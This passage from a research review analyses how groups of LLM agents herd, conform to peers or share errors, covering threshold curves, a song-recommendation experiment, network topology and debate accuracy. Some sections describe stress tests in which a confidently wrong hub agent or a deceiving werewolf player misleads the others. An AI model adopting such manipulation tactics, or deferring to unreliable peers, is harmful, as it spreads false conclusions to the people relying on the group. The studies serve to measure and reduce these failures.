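They also varied the peer's description. A peer described as having a graduate degree changed the agent's answer in 51% of cases, compared with 46% for one described as having a high school diploma. A claim to expertise in the subject raised the rate from 48% to 55%. Giving weight to expertise is sensible if the description is true, but an agent in a debate usually cannot check whether it is.

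Other effects are harder to justify. When a prompt gave the number or percentage of peers on each side, agents mostly went with the larger side. When it listed the same peers by name, agents were more likely to keep their answer once three or more peers agreed with them, even if others disagreed. They also switched more often if the prompt listed the disagreeing peers first. Instructions to be agreeable or stubborn had almost no effect on factual questions.

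In a final test, Cho and colleagues had five agents each answer a question the model had been unsure about, then revise after reading the other four agents' responses. They counted a group as correct only if all five agents gave the right answer, which happened in 4% of cases before discussion and 18% after it. The share rose to 29% when they combined the features that produced the most switching: graduate peers, stated reasons and disagreement shown first. Agents that reasoned step by step without reading the others' responses reached 23%.

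More switching went with better results in this case, but the peers also gave reasons, which may have helped on their own. When a single peer gave only the second most likely answer, switching lowered accuracy on factual questions.

### How many peers it takes

Agents often read several peers at once. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how an agent's chance of accepting a claim rises with the number of peers who accept it. They gave their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and told it that some of its ten peers had accepted the forecast and the rest had not given an opinion. The model could answer only "adopt" or "decline", and they calculated the chance of each answer from the model's probabilities.

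The chance that the model adopted a forecast followed an S-shaped curve as more peers endorsed it. The first few endorsements had little effect, the next few raised the chance steeply, and then it levelled off. The threshold, the number of peers at which the chance reached 50%, depended on how plausible the forecast was and who endorsed it. A plausible forecast needed three expert peers or about nine unreliable ones. An ordinary temperature needed more support if the model had just read that Boston was having a heat wave. This is roughly what a Bayesian agent would do, since it needs more support for less likely claims and from less reliable sources.

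The agent's assigned personality mattered at least as much. Sceptical agents never accepted the forecast, while credulous ones accepted it after one endorsement. The standard instruction was to accept a claim if enough trusted peers accepted it, unless it was clearly false. This rule is almost a threshold itself, so it is unsurprising that the agents showed one.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found S-shaped curves without such an instruction, mostly on questions of opinion. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini did so even when a minority disagreed. How easily an agent changed its answer also depended on whether it was moving from yes to no or from no to yes.

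Banerjee and Moghaddas then let 30 agents influence one another. They compared a clustered network, where an agent's contacts are often each other's contacts, with a random one in which agents had the same number of contacts on average. They chose a forecast near the tipping point because highly plausible claims spread through the whole group on either network. The forecast reached 67% of agents on the clustered network and 43% on the random one. Clustering helps a claim spread because two early believers are more likely to share a contact, who then hears it from both.

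Consensus was also harder to remove than to establish when agents could drop the belief, depending on how many peers still held it. The researchers gradually added and then removed permanent believers. The belief spread only once a substantial share of agents were permanent believers, but after everyone had adopted it, everyone kept it even when no permanent believers remained. The difference was greatest for the least plausible forecast.

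This happened because every agent by then saw all its peers agreeing. The experiment removed support for the belief but introduced nothing against it, such as a new forecast or a peer who argued the opposite, so it does not show how well a false consensus would survive contrary evidence. Permanent believers had much less effect in Dhayalkar's simulations. When they made up 10% of a group, they mainly prevented agreement, and they moved the group's final average by at most 0.15.

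A single adoption curve may not apply to agents with different numbers of contacts. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) measured how often the model Mistral 7B shared a political post after reading how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. When two of ten had shared the post, the model did so at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Banerjee and Moghaddas express every agent's surroundings as a number out of ten, so their simulations leave out the effect of the number of contacts.

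Baumann and Starnini measured an agent's response separately for each number of contacts and used it to predict how posts would spread among 1,000 agents. These predictions closely matched full simulations with the model, while predictions from the fraction alone often failed. The result shows that measuring how one agent revises its answer can predict how a group behaves if the test matches what agents will see in the group, although sharing a post to attract attention is not the same as believing it.

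### Bayesian, averaging or neither

AI agents come closest to Bayesian learning when a message gives them a clear reason to change their answer. They usually become more confident as independent support grows, hold on longer to answers they are sure of, and trust accurate sources more. Even when they adjust by the wrong amount, they often adjust in the right direction. Gemma's response to agreeing advice was nearly right in both direction and size.

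In some single exchanges, an agent's update is consistent with averaging its credence with the other agent's. In Dhayalkar's tests, about a third to three quarters of updates fell between the two agents' credences, depending on the model. But the guarantee that a changing network will reach agreement depends on every update staying within that range, and a few updates outside it can shift the whole group.

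Neither rule explains why an agent changes its credence when nobody has told it anything, or why its answer depends on the order of the messages or the colour of a label. An agent also departs from Bayesian updating when it gives up a fairly confident answer because an adviser who is no more accurate than chance disagrees. This is the clearest case of herding among these revisions.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares how models change their beliefs with the changes Bayes' rule requires, and finds a match that weakens as an interaction goes on. Testing an agent on a single revision of its answer may therefore overstate how well it will reason in the fourth or fifth round.

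## Do groups of AI agents herd, or do they only share the same errors?

An AI agent often gives up its own answer too easily when others disagree. This does not by itself explain why a whole group ends up wrong, because agents that run on the same model may have made the same mistake before reading each other's answers. Both causes appear in experiments that can separate them.

### How to tell herding from shared error

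To distinguish herding from shared errors, an experimenter needs to compare the group's answers with the independent baseline and also compare parallel runs, in which several copies of the group do the same task without contact with each other. Agents that only share an error give the same wrong answer alone and together, whereas agents that herd depart from the baseline, and identical groups of them can reach different conclusions.

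Suppose a developer runs many copies of a six-agent group on an outage that an expired certificate caused. The table shows three possible results:

| Agents who blame the release when alone | Agents who blame it after discussion | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% on average | shared error |
| 50% | 100% in half of the groups, 0% in the others | herding |
| 85% | 100% in nearly every group | shared error, made worse by herding |

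In the third row, the agents herd, but the parallel runs all end the same way because almost every group starts with a majority for the release and the remaining agents join it. A developer who looked only at the parallel runs would see a shared error and miss the herding, which appears only in the rise from 85% to 100%.

Baseline agents, which answer alone, need the same model, instructions and evidence as the agents in groups, and as many chances to answer. The small models that Dhayalkar tested changed their credences when merely asked to reconsider, so an experimenter should compare five rounds of discussion with five rounds in which agents reconsider alone, rather than with a single first answer.

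A gap between the groups and the baseline proves that the agents influenced one another, but not all influence is herding. An agent that changes its mind after reading F's log entry has learned something. To call the change herding, the experimenter must also know that the agents gave the messages too much weight.

### A common model or conformity

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations that deploy agents, describes two separate failures that can produce a false consensus. The first, which it calls monoculture collapse, occurs when agents built on the same or similar models fail on the same inputs. In the guide's invented example, five fraud detectors derived from one model all miss the same new scheme, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The second, conformity bias, requires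 contact between agents. One agent makes a mistake, others accept and repeat it, and each agent that joins them adds to the pressure on the rest.

The guide suggests different tests for monoculture and conformity. To look for a monoculture, a developer gives every agent the same new cases separately and measures how alike the answers are. Automatic measures of similarity can mislead because two agents may express the same idea in different words. To look for conformity, the developer shows an agent invented answers from peers, varies how many of them agree, and counts how often the agent abandons a correct answer. The developer can also change the order in which agents speak, since an error that all agents share from the start should not depend on who goes first. Reid and colleagues recommend these tests but do not measure how common either failure is.

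Running such tests requires control over the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up report, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs from systems in which several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. A company that runs all six agents can isolate each one and collect a baseline. If four of them belong to suppliers, it needs the suppliers' help to do this.

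### The song experiment

Hashemi and colleagues ran the largest experiment with both comparisons, using 168,480 agents in all. An AI music program wrote the 48 songs for the experiment, so neither the songs nor their reputations could have been in any model's training data. The agents received titles and lyrics but no audio. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It picked four titles from the list, read their lyrics and decided which of those songs to recommend to others.

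In eight of the sixteen worlds for each model, agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order. Hashemi and colleagues call this weak influence. In the other eight, agents also saw the counts, but the songs were sorted from most to least recommended. They call this strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues compared the results with Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose which songs by unknown bands to download. Music Lab had the same arrangement of separate worlds and an independent group.

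To measure how far a world moved from the baseline, they used a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum over all songs of p × ln(p / q)

p is a song's share of the recommendations in that world, and q is its share among the independent agents. D is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. Averaged over the models, D was about nine times the human value under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Every model departed from its baseline by more than chance would explain.

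The ninefold difference in D overstates how much further the shares moved, because D grows faster than the shift in shares. Suppose there are only two songs and independent agents split evenly between them. A world that splits 60 to 40 has a divergence of 0.020. One that splits 80 to 20 has a divergence of 0.193, which is nearly ten times as large, although the shares moved only three times as far.

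Parallel worlds also diverged. To measure how much two groups differ by chance, Hashemi and colleagues repeatedly split the independent agents into two random halves, each the size of one world. The halves were almost identical. When counts were shown, all 13 models produced larger differences between worlds than people did. When the list was also sorted by popularity, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly below the human level. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

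### How much the first 30 agents decide

In most worlds, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted what the remaining 690 would recommend better than the songs' independent appeal did. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match:

| | Weak influence: independent appeal | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: independent appeal | Strong influence: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
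| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Agents appear to be herding when the early choices in their world predict later ones much better than independent choices do. A high correlation with the first 30 agents does not prove herding by itself, because agents with the same tastes would resemble the agents before them even if they never saw a count. For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the rest almost perfectly, while independent appeal hardly predicted them at all.

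The agents did share tastes. Hashemi and colleagues measured how unequally the recommendations were spread, on a scale where 0 means all songs did equally well and a value near 1 means one song got nearly all the recommendations. Agents who saw no counts reached 0.45, compared with 0.19 for people. Under strong influence, the agents' figure rose to 0.79. More than half of that inequality was there before any agent learned what another had chosen, but someone who saw only the final charts would attribute all of it to herding.

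More of the inequality came from shared taste, and less from influence, with reasoning models than with the other models. Inequality rose from 0.53 to 0.72 with reasoning models and from 0.40 to 0.84 with the others.

People's early mistakes also tended to fade. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations chronologically into two halves, and the second half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Among AI agents, the second half was closer in some worlds and farther away in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Each world stopped after 720 agents, so a longer run might still have corrected the agents' early mistakes.

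More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence. Under weak influence it was −0.55, just short of statistical significance. But models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves. Also, nobody paid or instructed the agents to agree, and doing so might have made even the capable ones easier to sway.

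The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. People listened to songs by real bands and could sample as many as they liked, while agents read machine-written lyrics and always sampled four. People also favoured the top of any list much more than most models did, so some of the apparent herding in the human worlds with an ordered list may be reluctance to scroll. Comparisons among the models are more reliable because they all had the same songs and instructions.

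No song was the correct one to recommend, so the experiment shows herding but not false belief. Popularity may be a fair reason to recommend a song, though it was poor evidence here because different songs took the lead in similar worlds. Each agent acted only once and saw the totals from all earlier agents, so the results do not cover agents that answer repeatedly or change neighbours.

### When everyone listens to the same agent

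Liu and colleagues studied tasks with right answers, and they offer a theory of when agents herd. They recompute the influence graph in every round from the messages so far. A source gets a high score with a reader if the reader has heard a lot from it and if the source has standing in the group, meaning that other influential agents also read it. The reader then divides its attention among its sources according to a setting called attention width, β:

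share of source j = (score of j)^(1/β) / sum of (score)^(1/β) over all sources

Suppose a reader's three sources score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 1, the reader gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of its attention. At β = 10, the shares are almost equal, at 35%, 33% and 32%. At β = 0.1, the top source gets 99.4%.

A narrow width is dangerous when all readers rank the same agent first. Call that agent the hub, and suppose the hub itself ranks one other agent first. Nearly all the weight in the group's final opinion then ends up with those two. Liu and colleagues prove that the effective sample size is at most

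2 / (1 − r)², where r = (d − 1) × e^(−g/β)

as long as r is below 1. Here d is the largest number of sources that any agent has, and g is the logarithm of the ratio between an agent's two highest scores, taken for the agent with the smallest ratio. If 24 agents all read one another, every top source scores twice as high as the next, and β is 0.1, the bound is about 2.1. Adding agents hardly helps. The bound stays at 8 or below for any β up to 0.18 in this group, and for any β up to 0.09 in a group of 1,000.

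The effective sample size can equal the number of agents at a wide setting, but only if links run both ways and every agent has the same number of them. Liu and colleagues calculated it for networks of 12 agents. It was 12 at every width when all agents had the same number of links, but rose from 3.0 at a narrow width to 9.8 at a wide one when a few agents had most of the links.

Narrow attention did little harm when agents did not agree on whom to follow. In one test, 12 agents estimated a number while a central agent insisted on a wrong value. With narrow attention, the group's error was almost eight times as large when the attention scores included agents' standing as when they left it out.

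In related estimation tests, the theory's weighted average explained 74% of the variation in the groups' actual estimates, compared with 28% for a plain average of their first estimates. But the theorem that connects the formula to real agents applies only if the agents keep some weight on their own first answers. The discussion experiments did not require this, so the theory does not imply their results, although they agree with it.

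### A confidently wrong agent at the hub

For the discussions, Liu and colleagues used HiddenBench, Li and colleagues' set of tasks with scattered facts. All agents ran on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The agent at the hub gave the same wrong answer in every round and did not read the other agents' messages. Liu and colleagues also used Werewolf, a game in which villagers must find the one player who is a werewolf. Every villager had a true alibi for someone, and together the alibis identified the werewolf. But the werewolf was at the hub and accused an innocent player.

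In a control condition, they removed the fixed wrong answer or the false accusation. The table shows how often groups were right, with eight agents in HiddenBench and six in Werewolf:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, wrong agent at the hub | 8% | 67% | 73% |
| HiddenBench, control | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Werewolf, false accusation from the hub | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| Werewolf, control | 71% | 66% | 91% |

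At the narrowest setting, the wrong agent severely hurt performance in both tasks, and larger groups were no safer. HiddenBench accuracy at that setting was 5% with 24 agents, and the villagers never found the werewolf in groups of any size up to 16.

Liu and colleagues describe the collapse as herding, but it is at least as plausible that the way they set the width left most agents uninformed. The language model has no width setting, so the program that runs the agents ranks each reader's sources, adds their messages to the reader's prompt until they cover 90% of the reader's attention, and withholds the rest. At β = 0.1, most agents received only the hub's message.

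In one HiddenBench task, a research team must flee a chemical spill, and the facts that all the agents share favour Maple Lodge. Different agents know that the road there is washed out, that the chemical cloud is drifting towards Pine Retreat, and that Cedar Station has a working radio. At the narrow setting, an agent with no private fact read only the hub. The hub mentioned the cloud and chose Maple Lodge, and the agent chose it too. At the wide setting, the agent also read about the road and the radio, and it chose Cedar Station. Because the shared facts already favoured Maple Lodge, the agent might have made the same mistake without reading the hub.

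The wide setting is a better test of herding because the agents there read the wrong verdict together with nearly all the evidence. The wrong agent made little difference in this setting. HiddenBench groups were right 73% of the time with it and 72% without it, and Werewolf groups were right 87% of the time with it and 91% without it. The other agents could resist one confident agent that was wrong when they had the facts to contradict it. The experiment did not test whether they could resist a wrong majority.

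In the control without the wrong agent, HiddenBench accuracy fell from 72% to 58% as the width narrowed, which is roughly the effect of reading fewer messages. Adding the wrong agent at the narrow setting lowered accuracy further, to 8%. Part of that further drop may be herding, but a hub that never updates also fails to pass on what it could have learned.

### Links that depend on beliefs

The formula for effective sample size holds only if the agents' initial errors are independent of who influences whom. Liu and colleagues therefore exclude links chosen based on agents' beliefs from all their results about the variance of the group's estimate. Their experiments used fixed communication networks, which meet this condition.

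Choosing which agent to follow based on the agents' estimates can create a bias that none of them has. For example, two agents independently estimate a number, and each is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. If the system decides beforehand which one to follow, its errors average out to zero over many tasks. If it always follows the agent with the higher estimate, it is too high in three cases out of four and overestimates by 5 on average. The effective sample size is 1 in both cases.

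This exclusion matters for changing graphs because a system that matches agents by the content of their messages may well make links depend on beliefs. A developer cannot use the bound on effective sample size to judge how far to trust such a group.

### Near-total agreement among larger models

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude that larger models make cascades worse, which seems to contradict the song experiment. They had four agents, acting as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, decide on 5,760 invented loan applications. The agents took turns, and each read the application and everything the earlier agents had written. With a model of 3 billion parameters, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion or more, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1%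 of errors.

The 99.9% agreement in the pipeline could be an information cascade, in which later agents ignore their own reading of the application, or it could arise because four copies of one model read the application in the same way. Other conditions in the study could show which it is. In one, a single agent decides alone, and in another, the four agents answer separately and a judge, also a language model, makes the decision. But Bajaj and colleagues do not report how often the four separate answers agreed. If they also agreed 99.9% of the time, the agreement in the pipeline would be no sign of herding, but if they agreed 75% of the time, the later agents in the pipeline must often have followed the earlier ones.

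The effect of role order is better evidence of influence, because a shared error cannot explain it. With Llama 3.1 70B, the approval rate ranged from 71.5% to 93.2% across the 24 possible orders, although the applications and instructions stayed the same. Groups that started with the risk manager approved the fewest loans, and those that started with the data scientist approved the most.

The first agent in every chain had not read any other agent's answers, so its own answers are a rough independent baseline. If later agents agree with it 99.9% of the time, the chain's approval rate is nearly the same as the first agent's. The strictest and most lenient roles would then differ on at least a fifth of the applications when answering first. The strict role must have approved most of those when it came later in the chain, which would mean it deferred heavily.

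That calculation conflicts with another statement by Bajaj and colleagues, that the roles' approval rates are much closer together when each agent works alone. An agent at the start of a chain also works alone, so its rate should be the same in both cases. The main text also gives a range of 14 percentage points for the 70-billion-parameter models, while the appendix gives almost 22. The effect of order is probably real, but the 99.9% figure is too uncertain to show how strong the herding is.

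Even if the figure is right, it is compatible with the song experiment, because larger models are not always more capable. The models that herded least over songs were mostly reasoning models, and Bajaj and colleagues tested none of those. In the song experiment, larger models did not consistently herd less. Among three Gemma 3 models under weak influence, the correlation with independent appeal was 0.31 for the smallest, 0.68 for the middle one and 0.34 for the largest.

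The agents also read different things. A count of recommendations contains no argument, whereas an agent in the loan pipeline reads a full justification. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that larger models write more persuasive justifications. That would make capable agents more likely to sway others, even if they were no easier to sway themselves, but the experiment does not test persuasiveness separately. The song experiment deserves more weight on whether capable models herd less, because it measured what every model did without contact with other agents.

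### What discussion adds to a vote

The independent baseline also shows whether agents gain anything by reading one another. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote on their first answers is right 68% of the time. If the agents then discuss the question and each adopts the majority view, every agent is also right 68% of the time. The discussion raises each agent's accuracy by eight percentage points, but the group does no better than it would by voting without discussion.

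A fair test of debate therefore compares its final answer with a vote on the agents' first answers, not with a single agent's answer. The gain from voting depends on the agents making independent errors. If all five agents make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 60% of the time, and so is a debate in which everyone follows the majority. Reid and colleagues cite Estornell and Liu, who showed that debates among similar models can settle on the majority view, even when it is a misconception the models share.

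Discussion improves the agents' average accuracy only if more answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. If 60% of first answers are right, there are three right answers for every two wrong ones, so agents must be one and a half times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one just to keep accuracy the same. At 80%, they must be four times as likely. Hashemi and colleagues cite two findings that suggest this is difficult. In one study, agents in a debate lost accuracy because they abandoned correct answers. In another, peers who agreed on a wrong answer hurt accuracy more than peers who agreed on a right one helped it.

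When a judge replaces discussion, the result depends on one agent, unlike in a vote. In the parallel version of the loan experiment, the agents could not influence one another, yet the judge with 3 billion parameters approved 95% to 100% of applicants at every level of credit score. Small models could thus produce a useless result even without any contact. The larger Llama model approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

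The case for discussion is strongest when agents hold different evidence. A vote cannot use a fact that only one voter knows, such as F's log entry in the outage. In Liu and colleagues' control condition, the HiddenBench groups were right about 72% to 77% of the time when β was 1 or more, compared with the 30.1% that Li and colleagues measured on the same set of tasks. The two studies differed in their models, selection of tasks and instructions. Liu and colleagues told each agent to state the facts that others might not have and to pool everything it read.

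## Does it matter to AI agents how they are connected, and whether their neighbours stay the same?

Agents can copy or learn only from agents whose output they read, so the communication graph should affect both how much they herd and how much evidence they miss. Researchers test this by giving the same task to the same kind of agents connected by different graphs. Most of these experiments keep each graph fixed while the agents work, but a few also compare agents that keep their neighbours with agents that get new ones.

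### More neighbours and faster agreement

In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had groups of seven agents check 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Each agent gave a verdict of true or false, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short justification. It then read its neighbours' reports and answered again, for up to ten rounds, stopping early if all seven agreed. Agents had from two neighbours, on a ring, to six, on the complete graph.

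In most runs, a formula had the last word on each agent's new verdict. It gave the agent's own verdict a weight of α times its confidence, gave each neighbour's verdict a weight of (1 − α) times that neighbour's confidence, and chose the side with more weight. In other runs, Han and colleagues removed the formula and the confidence scores, so that only the text an agent read could change its answer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o:

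| How agents updated | Accuracy, 2 neighbours | Accuracy, 6 neighbours | Rounds to agree, 2 neighbours | Rounds to agree, 6 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, α = 0 | 70% | 74% | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Formula, α = 0.75 | 79% | 85% | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Formula, α = 1 | 78% | 80% | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Text only | 71% | 76% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

With six neighbours, groups agreed sooner and were more accurate. The same was true of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B at every setting. This is the opposite of the Zollman effect, in which densely connected groups are less accurate because they stop gathering evidence too early. These agents gathered no new evidence between rounds, so a dense graph only let each agent read more opinions.

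The text-only runs are the most relevant to ordinary agent systems, which rarely use such a formula. The formula also makes the comparison between graphs harder to interpret, because the same α gives an agent's own verdict less relative weight when it has more neighbours. Suppose all agents are equally confident and α is 0.75. On the ring, an agent's own verdict has a weight of 0.75 and its two neighbours' verdicts have a total weight of 0.5, so the neighbours can never overrule it. On the complete graph, the six neighbours' verdicts have a total weight of 1.5, and five of them together can overrule it. Moving from two neighbours to six therefore also makes each agent less independent.

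Han and colleagues also found that GPT-4o groups with many links and little self-reliance more often reached wrong verdicts with high confidence. Denser groups were more accurate overall, but their confidence was a worse guide to which verdicts a person should check. Han and colleagues call these confident errors cascades, but all seven agents ran on the same model, so they may have shared the error from the start.

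The gains in accuracy are also uncertain. Han and colleagues report only that standard errors stayed below nine percentage points, and every gain in the table is smaller than that. At least one of their other figures must be wrong. They give an average majority of 55% for GPT-3.5 on the text-only ring, but with seven agents and two possible verdicts, the majority always includes at least four agents, or 57%. The effect had the same direction for all three models, so its direction is more believable than its size.

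Han and colleagues also tested graphs in which a central agent read the other agents' output once and decided for the group. When the central agent ran on GPT-4o, its decision matched 87% of the verdicts from other GPT-4o agents and 74% of those from GPT-3.5 agents. Han and colleagues suggest that the central agent was more receptive to reasoning like its own. But two copies of a model tend to agree even when neither reads the other, so shared errors could also explain the difference.

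### Keeping or changing neighbours on questions with right answers

*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between fixed and changing neighbours. Eight agents running on the same model answered a question alone and then revised their answers until round 14, each reading two others per round. In one version, the agents stayed in a fixed ring. In another, each agent got two randomly chosen neighbours before every round.

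With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy across five sets of questions on science, mathematics and general knowledge was 76.3% on the ring and 76.9% when neighbours changed at random. It was 77.1% when each agent kept one neighbour and changed the other. Wang and colleagues then compared the ring with randomly changing neighbours on three of the question sets, using four models that included the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. They found no consistent advantage for either. Changing neighbours did better in six of the twelve comparisons, worse in two and the same in four.

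Changing neighbours was unlikely to matter much in this task because every agent saw the whole question, so no agent had evidence that another lacked. Each new neighbour was also another copy of the same model, and accuracy was close to its peak by round 5 at the latest.

The result could be different if one agent had a fact that the others needed, like F's log entry in the outage. Suppose that F is one of these eight agents and that every agent repeats what it has read. After two rounds of reading, five agents on the ring have the entry, compared with about six on average if the neighbours change at random. But on the ring two agents read F in every round, whereas with random neighbours there is a 9% chance in any round that nobody does. So if F mentions the entry only once and neighbours are random, the other agents may never read it. An experiment could test this by giving agents on both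 kinds of graph the scattered facts from HiddenBench.

### Agreeing on a word

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of lasting neighbours more precisely, though on a task without a right answer. In its naming game, two agents meet and each says one of two words, such as "young" or "old". Both agents gain points if the words match and lose points otherwise. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. The group counts as having formed a convention when the words match in more than 98% of meetings.

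The simulations had between 1,000 and 100,000 agents, too many to run a language model for each. Passaro and colleagues used tables from earlier research that list how likely a model is to say each word after every possible set of remembered meetings. They had tables for four models and eleven pairs of words. In the first of four networks, any agent could meet any other, and in the second, each agent had exactly four neighbours. The number of neighbours varied only slightly between agents in the third network, while the fourth had a few highly connected hubs.

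With Llama 3.1 70B and the words "young" and "old", groups never agreed when any agent could meet any other. They agreed in every run on the four-neighbour network and the nearly equal one. This could be because each agent had few neighbours or because those neighbours stayed the same.

An annealed network separates the two explanations. Before each meeting, the program redraws all the links at random while keeping each agent's number of neighbours the same. When Passaro and colleagues ran the two successful networks this way, no group of any size reached agreement in any run, so agreement had depended on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly.

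The result for the four-neighbour network can be predicted mathematically. If an agent's four links are random before every meeting, its next partner is equally likely to be anyone in the group, just as on the network where everyone can meet. The result for the nearly equal network is more informative because its agents differ somewhat in how many links they have.

Keeping the same neighbours did not always help groups agree. Llama groups also failed to agree on "more" or "less" when everyone could meet, and no network led them to agree except in a tenth of the runs with 1,000 agents and four neighbours each. In the 42 other combinations of model and word pair, groups agreed whether or not their neighbours stayed the same. In these combinations, redrawing the links on the network with hubs made agreement faster in 31 cases, slower in three and no different in eight. It typically cut the time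 to agreement by 14%, and by 45% in the ten slowest cases. Agents that keep the same neighbours can agree locally on a different word from the rest of the group, which takes time to undo.

Local words also persist among agents that query a language model at every meeting. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) had 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents choose among ten letters on eight fixed networks, where each agent had three neighbours. More rival letters remained in use on networks with tight clusters or long paths between agents. Agents that connected different parts of a network matched their partners least often, presumably because they met agents from groups that had settled on different letters.

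The effect of the network also depended on how much the agents remembered. When agents remembered ten meetings, groups on the clustered networks settled after 190 meetings, compared with 615 on the other networks, but the clustered groups often settled on several letters at once. When agents remembered only two meetings, the clustered groups took longer to settle, at 926 meetings compared with 419. Results from agents that see only the latest round may therefore not apply to agents that carry a long transcript.

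In these games, no evidence favours one word over another, so the results are about agreement, not truth. By analogy, keeping the same neighbours might help a small set of agents keep a minority view, which could be useful or harmful depending on whether the view is right. The annealed control changes links before every meeting, so it is uncertain how far its results apply to AI systems that change links once per round or less often.

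### Searching for a better option

Agents in the Bala-Goyal model choose what to try next after seeing their neighbours' results. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) used a similar setup, in a search task first used with people. Sixteen agents, each running on the open model gpt-oss-120b, searched a grid of 101 by 101 points for the highest payoff. In each of 15 rounds, an agent chose a point and learned its payoff, which could be up to 100. It could also see every point its three neighbours had tried and the payoff at each.

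In 480 games, agents picked the exact centre of the grid for 7,677 of their 7,680 first choices, so the sixteen agents in each game typically learned the value of only one point in that round. By round 15, they were usually within two or three points of one another. Depending on the difficulty of the grid, only 25% to 54% of groups had found a payoff of 99 or more.

Many groups therefore settled on a good area and stopped exploring before they found the best one. He and colleagues also ran two programs designed for this kind of search, which saw the same information as the language-model agents. The programs ended up just as close together but found a near-perfect payoff in 91% to 99% of games, so gathering in one place was not itself the problem.

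Adding one sentence to the prompt, an instruction to choose the first point at random, raised the average payoff over the whole game by 9.4 points. It also raised the share of groups that found a near-perfect payoff to between 62% and 76%. With this instruction, groups did better on networks with shorter paths between agents, as human groups had done in the original experiment, but the best and worst of the eight networks differed by less than three points. Without the instruction, which network a group used had no detectable effect.

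He and colleagues found no sign that networks with long paths helped on the harder grids, where slower communication might have preserved variety. But the Zollman effect depends on unlucky batches of results that lead agents to abandon the best option, and these cannot occur here because each point on the grid gives the same payoff every time. In this task, agents are more likely to be misled by a fairly good payoff that draws everyone away from a better one.

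The study counted a choice as a copy if it fell within three points of a neighbour's previous choice. By that measure, 77% of the agents' choices after the first round were copies, compared with 54% of people's. But agents that start in the same place and think alike will often land near one another without copying. He and colleagues did not test language-model agents that saw no neighbours, so herding and shared behaviour are hard to separate here too. The networks were also fixed throughout, so the experiment does not show whether changing neighbours would have kept the search going longer.

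*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) used a simpler task that more closely resembles choosing between two treatments. In each of 20 rounds, ten agents running on Qwen2.5 7B chose between a safe option that paid 10 and an unknown one that paid 24 but cost 8 to try. The unknown option was better, with a net payoff of 16. Each agent could see what its neighbours had chosen but not what they had earned.

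In this task, links kept agents from giving up on the better option. The total score, which counts early rounds more than later ones, rose from 1,823 with no links to 2,031 when every agent could see every other. A group that always chose the safe option would score 1,283, and one that always chose the better option would score 2,053. The agents therefore achieved about 70% of the possible gain over always choosing the safe option when they had no links, and about 97% when they were all linked.

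However, we can learn little from the result about how evidence spreads through a network, because the system announced the best reward found so far to the whole group. Once one agent had tried the unknown option, all ten knew its reward, whether or not they were linked. The links could then only encourage agents to imitate those who had already switched. Four different networks with the same number of links gave scores within 2% of one another.

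In the main tests, the links were set after round 1 and then stayed fixed. In a side analysis, Ilami and Heydari changed the graph during the game by concentrating the links in the early or late rounds. Scores in this task differed by less than 1% from those with a steady number of links. Here again, a change of neighbours could not cut any agent off from the key fact.

### Why the studies disagree about network shape

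Dhayalkar concludes that network shape does not matter, because a network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the simulated groups' final credence. Other experiments report large effects. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured and which tasks they chose.

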